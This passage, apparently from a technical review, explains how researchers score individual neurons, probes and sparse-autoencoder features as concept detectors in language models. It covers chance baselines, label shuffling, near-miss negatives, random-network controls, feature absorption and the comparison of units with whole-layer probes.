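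The chance level of AP also caused trouble in the tests on known units. On the 1,000 classes of the image dataset ImageNet, which are equally common, AP separated correct from incorrect pairs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.9999. Adding 400 broader classes, which cover more images, lowered AP's score to 0.11 and AUROC's from 0.94 to 0.81. This is probably because every unit has a higher AP for a common concept, so wrong pairs that involve common concepts outscore correct pairs that involve rare ones. The problem does not arise when ranking units for a single concept, because the share of positives is the same for every unit.

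AP and AUROC are both defensible for picking the best units for one concept, but AUROC is easier to compare between concepts. Correlation is worth reporting alongside either. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from the hidden units researchers usually study, so correlation's lead in this test is weaker evidence for hidden units.

Their results also count against the common shortcut of reading a unit's most activating sentences to see whether they fit the concept. If a unit responds only to pets, its top sentences are all about animals, so "animal" seems to fit perfectly even though the unit doesn't respond to bears or flamingos. This way of judging descriptions failed the extra-labels test for every unit.

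### How high luck can reach

A simple calculation (not a published result) shows how good the best of hundreds of thousands of units can look by luck alone. If a unit ranks n₊ positive and n₋ negative sentences at random, its AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)).

With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the AUROC of a unit unrelated to the concept has a standard deviation of 0.041. The highest of 414,720 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unit in GPT-2 Large would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, this maximum would be about 0.58. Small datasets are much riskier, and with 12 positives and 48 negatives, the numbers in the study of personality traits, it would be roughly 0.9. Real units are correlated with each other, which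 tends to make the maximum lower.

Luck of this kind therefore cannot explain a score of 0.99 on a dataset of ordinary size. A unit with that score does separate the two sets of sentences, but it may be responding to a confound rather than the concept. Luck matters more when a study counts weak detectors. If a researcher tested each of the 414,720 units separately at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 20,700 would pass even if none had anything to do with the concept.

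In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions shown, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, reproduces the mistake on a language model. It describes running a BERT model with random weights on 300 film reviews and testing every layer for correlations with sentiment. Some correlations were significant without correction, though according to the paper, they probably would not survive one.

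Statistical theory can also bound the error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive such bounds for a search that compares one unit with many concepts, and the same argument covers a search that compares one concept with many units. If a dataset has N sentences with a share p of positives, then with probability 1 − δ no unit's measured AUROC differs from its true value by more than

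√(log(2M/δ) / (2p(1 − p)N)),

where M is the number of candidates. With 400 positives, 1,000 negatives, 414,720 units and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.17, so a measured AUROC of 0.95 guarantees a true value of at least 0.78. The bound assumes the worst case and is much looser than the estimate above. It does show how much a small share of positives costs. If only 14 of the 1,400 sentences were positive, the margin would be 0.77, which guarantees nothing useful.

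### Held-out sentences and shuffled labels

When a researcher scores the chosen units again on held-out sentences, the score of a unit chosen by luck falls back towards 0.5. The second test involves one unit instead of 414,720, so M in the formula becomes 1, and the margin for 1,400 new sentences shrinks from 0.17 to 0.08.

Held-out sentences test one unit at a time. To test the whole search, a researcher can shuffle the labels at random among the sentences, score every unit again, and record the highest score. After repeating this B times, the researcher compares the best real score with the best shuffled ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for the p-value:

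p = (1 + number of shuffles that did at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The test does not assume that units are independent, because the shuffled searches use the same activations with the same correlations. The model does not have to run again. Suau and colleagues estimated in 2020 that computing the average precision of all units in GPT-2 takes 13 seconds, and at that speed 100 shuffles take about 22 minutes. The researcher has to compare the best unit's score on the real labels with the best score from each shuffled search, because comparing it with the same unit's score under shuffled labels would ignore the search that selected the unit.

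*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes further checks for studies that use sparse probes to select neurons. One is to repeat the selection at least five times on resampled training data and treat an average Jaccard similarity below 0.7 between the selected sets as a warning. Fedzechkina and colleagues' expert sets from different draws of sentences overlapped by about 0.8, above that threshold. Another check is to repeat the selection on separate datasets, where an overlap near zero suggests that the neurons predict something specific to one dataset.

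Only the last of these checks offers much protection against a confound such as a keyword shared by the positive sentences, because the held-out and resampled positives contain the keyword too. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the keyword as well as to the concept, so a word detector easily passes that test.

### Near-miss negatives

Negatives that share the keyword or topic with the positives can expose confounds, but mixing a few into the negative set is not enough. Suppose the dataset for "bird" has 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, 100 of the negatives are about other animals, and a unit responds equally to every animal. It gives the 500 animal sentences the same score, higher than all the others. Its AUROC is 0.95 and its AP is about 0.8, so a researcher could easily report it as a good bird unit.

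Scoring the unit separately on each kind of negative fixes this. Its AUROC would be 1.0 against the 900 unrelated sentences and 0.5 against the 100 sentences about other animals, showing that it does not distinguish birds from other animals. A reliable estimate requires enough near-miss negatives. With 400 positives and 100 near-misses, the AUROC of a unit that ranks at random has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a score of 0.55 would be indistinguishable from chance.

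The researcher should choose the near-misses before looking at the results. If the researcher keeps adding near-misses until only one unit remains, those sentences have helped select the unit, and testing it requires new ones.

### Untrained networks

A unit can also separate the sentences without the model having learned anything. Researchers test for this by running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. The luck calculation above assumed that random units rank sentences at random, but the units of an untrained network do not. The network still turns each token into its own vector and passes it on, so its activations contain information about which words are in the sentence.

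Suppose that each unit in an idealised untrained network gives every token a random value, regardless of context. If the sentences contain 10,000 different tokens, a given unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being more active on "bird" than on any other token. Among 414,720 such units, about 41 would be perfect detectors for a dataset in which every positive sentence contains "bird" and no negative sentence does. A real untrained network would have fewer, because position and context add noise, but an AP of 1.00 on such a dataset would still be weak evidence that training had produced a bird unit.

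The published experiments test probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but their results support the same conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from each layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although their advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers still contain this information, since much of it is available from the token vectors alone. The comparison measures how much training adds to a score, which may be little even when the layer contains plenty of information.

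In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which passages activated the feature. In many settings the descriptions were about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. But features from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A unit search on a keyword dataset also could not distinguish features that detect particular tokens from features that are less tied to them.

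Random baselines are also useful within a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal SAEs on unmodified Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with versions in which one component stayed at or close to its random starting values. On a test of how well a few features predict a concept, the partly random versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. With 73,728 features to choose from in Gemma, some will match a concept fairly well even if their directions are largely random. The corresponding control for unit scoring is to score an equal number of random directions in the same layer. If the best of them score as well as the best units, the score is no evidence that individual units are special.

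The result depends on how the network is randomised. Heap and colleagues tried several methods. One replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and another kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. A third used the model's state before training. The first two resembled the trained model more closely than the third, possibly because the scale of the weights changes during training. Keeping the trained token vectors tests only whether the layers above them contribute anything.

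Fedzechkina and colleagues could test a nearly untrained network because Pythia's developers published the model's state after a single training step. At that point, the overlap between concepts' expert sets had no significant correlation with human judgements of similarity. By the end of training, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on model size, so training produced the resemblance to human judgements. The early model may still have had good detectors for single words, since even a network that assigns random values to tokens would have some. In such a network, though, the units for "cat" would overlap with those for "dog" no more than with those for "boat".

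Comparing the trained model with an untrained copy is more informative when the negative sentences use the keyword in another sense, because a unit that depends only on the current token cannot separate the two meanings. If the best unit in the trained model separates them on new sentences and the best unit in the untrained copy does not, that is good evidence that training produced a unit sensitive to the word's context.

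## Comparing single units, small groups, learned features and whole-layer classifiers

A researcher who has ruled out luck and confounds may still find that the best "bird" unit in a layer has an AUROC of 0.88, while a linear probe on the whole layer reaches 0.99. The model may spread the concept over many units, but the gap could have other causes. Researchers have also tried intermediate approaches, including probes restricted to a few units and networks that learn a new set of features from the activations.

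### Two concepts in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units. When a sentence mentions a bird, both activations rise by 1. When it mentions a boat, unit 1 rises by 1 and unit 2 falls by 1. Each concept is then a direction in the space of activations, (1, 1) for birds and (1, −1) for boats.

| The sentence mentions | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
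| a bird | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a boat | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Unit 1 has the same value for sentences that mention only a bird as for those that mention only a boat, and unit 2 has the same value for sentences that mention both as for those that mention neither. If the dataset has equal numbers of these four kinds of sentence, each unit has an AUROC of 0.875 for "bird". The sum of the two units perfectly separates sentences that mention a bird from those that don't, and a linear probe can easily learn that sum.

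Unit 1 is polysemantic, since it responds to two unrelated concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines superposition as representing more features than the space has dimensions. The example has no superposition, because there are as many units as concepts, and rotating the axes would give each concept its own unit. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction. Finding polysemantic units therefore does not by itself show that a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

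Adding a third concept, "tax", that lowers unit 1 by 2 creates superposition. If each sentence mentions at most one of the three concepts, simple formulas can still detect each concept. Unit 1 plus unit 2 is 2 for birds and 0 or less for everything else. Unit 1 minus unit 2 separates boats in the same way, and the negative of unit 1 separates tax. But a sentence about a tax on birds has the activations (−1, 1), which sum to 0, the same as for a sentence about none of the three concepts. No other weighting of the two units can separate birds from the rest in every combination of the concepts. This interference is a drawback of superposition, and it matters less when the concepts rarely occur together.

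Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in real models. They looked for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly on the probing data, but on a much larger body of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other things. Their summed activation separated the phrase nearly perfectly from every other word combination that Gurnee and colleagues observed, because the unrelated phrases rarely activated all three. Word combinations suit superposition well, since only one two-word phrase can end at a given token.

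### Probes limited to a few units

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1 it amounts to choosing one unit and a threshold, and with k equal to the size of the layer it is an ordinary linear probe. Choosing the units is difficult because a layer of 768 units has about 2 × 10²² possible groups of ten, too many to test.

Most methods score each unit separately and keep the top k. The score may be the absolute difference in the unit's mean activation between positives and negatives, the mutual information between the unit and the label, or the size of the unit's weight in a probe trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The units chosen this way can make a poor group. If the two-unit layer above had a third unit that copied unit 1, all three would have the same AUROC, and choosing unit 1 and its copy would work no better than choosing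 one of them.

Gurnee and colleagues added two methods that evaluate units together. Both start by keeping only the units with the largest mean differences. Adaptive thresholding then trains a probe, drops the units with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats until k units remain. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove no better group of size k exists among the units kept at the start, but it is practical only for small k. With either method, they trained a fresh logistic regression on the chosen units and measured its F1 score on new data.

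They ran these probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with k from 256 down to 1. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and facts about people. In early layers, the probes needed small groups of polysemantic neurons to detect the compound words. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to a broad context. One responded to French text, and another responded to the keyword "return" only in Go code.

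Larger models needed fewer neurons on average to detect a feature, but the pattern depended on the feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and compound words barely changed, and for some of the simplest features, such as capital letters, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing effects. A larger model has room for dedicated neurons for rarer features. It can also divide one broad feature among several neurons, such as separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting online, so that no single neuron detects "all capitals" as well as one in a smaller model does.

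They are cautious about calling any neuron monosemantic, because ruling out rare triggers would mean checking billions of tokens. The French neuron, for example, also responded to French names in text written in other languages. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. Most of its other activations were on section headings.

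Newer models often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks called experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used k-sparse probes to compare such models with dense ones, testing 12 models on 58 concepts. Expert neurons scored higher than dense models' neurons in all four categories of concept, and the advantage was largest at k = 1. OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, although it uses about one billion parameters per token and OLMo-7B uses seven billion. Models that sent each token to a smaller share of their experts also did better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent of its experts at a time, outscored Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

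The comparison probably favours the experts somewhat. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted them. F1 also depends on the share of positives, so the result depends on whether the routed samples stayed balanced. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens are positive, a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.95. For each concept, they also took the best score over every expert in every layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances of a high score. Still, the trend with routing suggests that searching single units may become more productive as model designs change.

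### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

When a study ranks units by importance and then trains a probe on the top k, a high accuracy may come from the ranking or from the probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by testing each ranking with more than one classifier. They used three rankings:

- The linear ranking trains a linear probe on the whole layer and sorts the units by the absolute size of their weights.
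- The Gaussian ranking models the activations for each label as a multivariate normal distribution. It then adds one unit at a time, always the one that most improves classification given those already chosen. The researcher fits the distribution only once, because a normal distribution over the whole layer also gives the distribution for any group of units.
- The "probeless" ranking trains nothing. It computes each unit's mean activation for every label and adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of labels. With two labels, this is simply the difference in means.

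The probeless ranking is a close relative of unit scoring, though it depends on the scale of each unit, as average precision does not.

Antverg and Belinkov tested the rankings on grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number, in nine languages and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. This gave 156 configurations of language, property and layer. For each configuration, they used the three rankings, their reversals and a random ranking. They gave the top k units of each ranking to a linear classifier and a Gaussian classifier, and varied k.

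In almost half of the configurations, the proper rankings did better than the random one, and the random one did better than the reversed ones, as hoped. The rest showed the first pitfall, in which one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the other with its best ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier won this way, and sometimes the linear one did. Comparing only the two complete methods would have suggested that the winner was better at finding the important units, although the same classifier also won with the least important ones.

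The Gaussian classifier had lower selectivity than the linear one, so its advantage came partly from memorising words. It failed where few or no units followed a normal distribution, and its accuracy there was sometimes worse than always guessing the most common label.

Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for each. In that comparison, the Gaussian ranking was best for small groups of units, even when the linear classifier used it, and the linear ranking was better for large groups. The probeless ranking did reasonably well but was usually worse than both, although the order changes when the test is whether the model uses the units. The probeless ranking was the most consistent across languages. Of the 100 units it ranked highest for singular and plural in Spanish, 70 were also in the top 100 for French, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

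### Features from sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that match no unit, one can look for the directions and treat each as a new unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this without labels. It turns a hidden representation h into a much longer vector z and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in z, so the network has to reconstruct each h from few features. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the example with three concepts in two units, an ideal SAE would have three features, one each for bird, boat and tax. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features. Researchers can score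 these features on labelled sentences the same way they score ordinary units.

The sparsity penalty can make a single feature miss cases of the concept it appears to detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the word "short". An SAE could reconstruct the activation for this word with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short". It incurs a smaller penalty if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaves the general feature inactive, because it then reconstructs the activation equally well with one active feature instead of two. The general feature still responds to other words that start with S, so it looks like a reliable detector, but it misses the cases that more specific features have absorbed.

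One study demonstrated feature absorption in a simulation with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered all four. When the second could occur only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. The study also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature with an F1 score of 0.81 for "starts with S" that did not respond to "short". A feature specific to "short" responded instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for the letter as the general feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In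 Gemma Scope, no SAE had a feature for first letters that matched a linear probe. SAEs with few active features tended to have precise features that missed many cases, while SAEs with many active features tended to have features that caught more cases but were less precise.

Absorption is easy to miss in a concept dataset. Suppose a "bird" feature is active on every bird sentence except those about herons, which make up 10 per cent of the positives, and on no negatives. The heron sentences tie with the negatives at zero, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A researcher would probably accept this feature, even though it misses every heron sentence. Scoring it separately on each kind of bird would reveal the problem.

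Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one broad feature into several narrower ones, such as one for words with a capital L and another for words with a small l. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with k-sparse probes, because F1 jumps from k = 1 to k = 2 when a concept is split between two features.

Researchers can also build features directly from neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) factorises feed-forward activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into groups of neurons that are active together. To test a group, the experimenters had a language model describe it from the inputs that activated it most, then compared its activity on new sentences written to fit the description with its activity on neutral ones. This tests whether a feature fits its description, but not whether a concept chosen in advance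 has a feature.

### Do learned features make better detectors?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help researchers train probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging logical entailment, and ran most of them on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 features, chosen by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples. They compared these with logistic regression, principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs, all trained directly on the model's activations.

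"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested how much researchers gain by adding SAE probes to their other probing methods. For each of 113 tasks, it chose the best method on validation data and measured that method's AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the training data was reduced to as few as two examples, when the share of positives varied from 5 to 95 per cent, or when up to half of the labels were corrupted.

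They also tested probes on data that differed from the training set. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The feature detected the English words, though a researcher might have described it as a feature for living rooms.

In one case, a single feature had an advantage. It tracked ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences, and 25 per cent of the original labels disagreed with the majority vote. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than logistic regression, probably because it had no weights that could adapt to the wrong labels. Single units should have the same advantage. However, the researchers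 could also find the bad labels with logistic regression, by reading the sentences on which it disagreed with the dataset.

Part of their paper explains how an earlier result in favour of SAEs could have arisen. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens but the ordinary probes still read only the last, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent. Letting the ordinary probes use all the tokens too, through a learned weighted average, reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7 per cent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from pooling. Taking the maximum of each residual-stream unit instead worked poorly, which suggests that the usual unit search may be unreliable on that part of the model.

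*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on the same concepts, using 500 at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive training examples, and the 72 negatives were the Gemma models' ordinary replies. The test set also contained hard negatives, which used a related word in another sense.

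The steering test changed the model's activations along a concept's direction while the model answered instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, instruction-following and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A method that inserts the concept but makes the answers less fluent therefore scores badly. The table gives averages over the four layers.

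| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature with the best AUROC on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

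The fifth row is unit scoring applied to learned features. It did far better than trusting the published descriptions, which suggests that many descriptions were wrong or too vague. But it did hardly better than counting words, which does not involve the language model. The three best methods were statistically indistinguishable, and all use the whole layer. The order of the methods changed little when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to each test, so that about 1 per cent of examples were positive. Detection was also a poor guide to steering, since the linear probe was almost the best detector and one of the worst ways to steer.

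*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They scored each feature by the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then compared these scores with each tag using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed two filters. On several sites, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. Dropping the filter for a feature's effect on the model's output made little difference, so choosing features by detection alone worked fairly well.

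Jørgensen and Hansen's result conflicts with AxBench less than it may seem to. AxBench drew 500 concepts from a list and tested how well an SAE handled them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that already had a well-matched feature. An SAE can have some features that steer very well and still lack a good feature for most of the concepts a researcher wants.

### Single neurons and learned features in current models

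None of these experiments tested ordinary neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared them with transcoder features in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. An SAE learns to rebuild its own input, while a transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Both use a few active features at a time. To make the comparison fair, Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features and kept only the most active ones on each token.

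The neurons matched or beat the transcoder features in all eight comparisons on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The individual tasks where the neurons did worse involved detecting particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 more phrases, and the transcoders did better, although the neurons still had a mean AUROC of 0.988.

They then looked at the passage of ordinary web text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neuron in almost none. The neurons separated the test sentences well, so they must have responded more to the phrase than to the negatives, but nearly all responded still more strongly to something the negatives did not include. This is probably the clearest evidence that a unit can have an excellent score without being a unit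 for the concept. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched the phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases, which agrees with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in such models are cleaner.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of the same asymmetry in SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set of data points, much as a concept dataset does, and derive conditions for when one SAE feature can represent a concept and when it takes several. They also show that if a feature is the best match for a concept, that concept may not be the best match for the feature.

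Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features nearly match a single neuron in both their input and output directions, and call these "neuron features". In late layers, they made up a minority of the dictionary but typically around half of all feature activations. They were also the most reproducible features. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each, trained from different random starting points, shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two with a million features each shared only about 22,000, roughly as many as the 20,480 neuron sides in the layer. A researcher who reports a learned feature for "bird" should therefore check whether it appears again in a second training run.

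Learned features still have some advantages. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, no neuron responded only to the colour red, but three polysemantic neurons responded to it along with other things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate it. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but clearly harder when it included weaker ones.

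This may explain part of a larger disagreement. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had exaggerated polysemanticity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the main estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 per cent of neuron sides have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7 per cent have two. Mowshowitz considers the work important but warns against treating the 90 per cent as a like-for-like rise from an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent. Cammarata's description allows for other uses at low activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons hardest to interpret. If most neurons do have one main job, scoring units is a more sensible way to search for a concept than it seemed a few years ago. But that job may not be the researcher's concept, as the two-word phrases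 showed.

### Translating activations into text

All of these methods except the SAE start from a list of concepts. A newer approach uses a language model to describe an activation in words. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, one copy of Claude learns to write an explanation of an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Since nobody knows what an activation really encodes, the method judges an explanation by how accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation. The tool helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages, a problem for which nobody would have had a concept dataset ready.

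Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the second model might rebuild the activation well from a description that is partly wrong. Labelled sentences would be a useful way to check the descriptions. A researcher could translate the activations for 500 bird sentences and 500 others, count how often each set of descriptions mentions birds, and compare the result with that of a linear probe.

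### What the gap can mean

The gap between the best unit and the whole-layer probe is meaningful only if both used the same sentences, pooling and held-out test. Kantamneni and colleagues raised the SAE win rate from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent by changing only the pooling. Unit searches usually score a unit by its maximum activation over the tokens, while probes often read the average or the last token, so the gap may partly reflect the difference in pooling.

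If the gap remains, it is a reason to plot the score against k. If the AUROC is 0.88 for one unit, 0.98 for four and 0.99 for the whole layer of 1,280, the concept is readable from very few units, though no single one is enough. If the score instead rises slowly until k reaches several hundred, the information is probably spread across many units. The researcher should also plot random groups of the same sizes, because Antverg and Belinkov found that a strong classifier can do well on random units.

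Even a steep rise from k = 1 to k = 4 does not prove superposition. The layer could have a separate monosemantic unit for each subcategory, such as one for each sport in Gurnee and colleagues' example of athletes, or one each for songbirds, poultry and seabirds. Checking which units are active together can reveal this, because normally only one of these subcategory units would respond to each sentence, whereas in superposition several units respond at once. But this check cannot distinguish superposition from a concept that combines several others. A "living female footballer" might activate separate units for being alive, being female and playing football, all at once.

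The gap between a probe and a single unit also depends on the layer. Nothing in the residual stream favours individual units, so a large gap is to be expected there and may disappear in the neurons of the feed-forward block. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with the concept, because a probe with 1,280 weights, unlike a single unit, can combine many weak cues about topic, length and style. The probe therefore needs near-miss negatives and word-count baselines as much as the unit does.

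If the best single unit scores almost as well as a probe trained on the whole layer, that unit is enough to detect the concept on these sentences, but other units may carry the same information. To find out, the researcher can remove the best unit, retrain the probe on the rest of the layer and see how far its score falls. If the score stays at 0.99, the remaining units also carry enough information to detect the concept.

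## Testing a model on a broad set of concepts

An average precision (AP) of 0.9995 for "bird" is hard to interpret without scores for other concepts and models, so Suau and colleagues tested ten models on all 1,641 of their concept datasets. When researchers compare models by fine-tuning each one on downstream tasks, the result depends on which tasks they pick, and the score mixes what the model learned in pretraining with what fine-tuning added. Scoring units on many concepts requires no fine-tuning. It also lets researchers see which concepts share units and which layers contain the detectors, which they can't learn from a single task score.

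### Concept expertise

For each concept c, let AP*(c) be the highest average precision that any unit in the model reaches. A model has "acquired" the concept if AP*(c) is at least some threshold γ. Suau and colleagues define concept expertise as the share of concepts acquired:

X(γ) = (number of concepts with AP*(c) ≥ γ) / (number of concepts).

The threshold was 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homograph concepts, which contrast one meaning of a word with its others. The combined figure is the number of acquired concepts of both kinds divided by 1,641. The table again counts 9D units per layer.

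| Model | Units | Sense concepts acquired (of 1,344) | Homographs acquired (of 297) | Concept expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI | 221,184 | 240 | 12 | 15.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 221,184 | 197 | 15 | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 414,720 | 202 | 10 | 12.9% |
| XLM | 221,184 | 125 | 16 | 8.6% |
| BERT-large | 221,184 | 101 | 17 | 7.2% |
| DistilBERT | 41,472 | 49 | 17 | 4.0% |
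| GPT-2 Medium | 221,184 | 49 | 9 | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 82,944 | 23 | 11 | 2.1% |
| BERT-base | 82,944 | 14 | 17 | 1.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 82,944 | 24 | 4 | 1.7% |

MNLI is a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on it raised the number of sense concepts acquired from 197 to 240. No model acquired more than 5.7 per cent of the homographs.

The low percentages come from the strict thresholds. In RoBERTa-large, almost every sense concept had a unit with an AP above 0.90. Suau and colleagues found a median of seven expert units per concept at a threshold of 0.95, and they conclude from this that transformers dedicate very specific groups of units to different concepts. The median doesn't show that, because the same seven units could also be experts for other concepts.

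With the AP threshold at 0.997, a single sentence can decide whether a model counts as having acquired a concept. If one negative sentence ranks above every positive, the unit's AP is 0.988 with 500 positives and 0.9935 with 1,000, the most that any dataset contains. A mislabelled negative that uses the keyword could therefore disqualify a perfect detector. The share of concepts acquired is also very sensitive to the threshold. Going by the published scores for GPT-2 Large, lowering it to 0.995 would raise the share of sense concepts acquired from 15 per cent to about a quarter.

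### Does expertise predict performance?

Suau and colleagues compared expertise with published results on the GLUE and SQuAD benchmarks, calculating r², the squared correlation across models, for each of 17 measures. The mean r² was 0.833 for expertise and 0.408 for model size. Results on one task predicted results on the others with a mean r² of 0.826, but obtaining those results requires fine-tuning on every task. They therefore proposed concept expertise as a way to rank models without fine-tuning.

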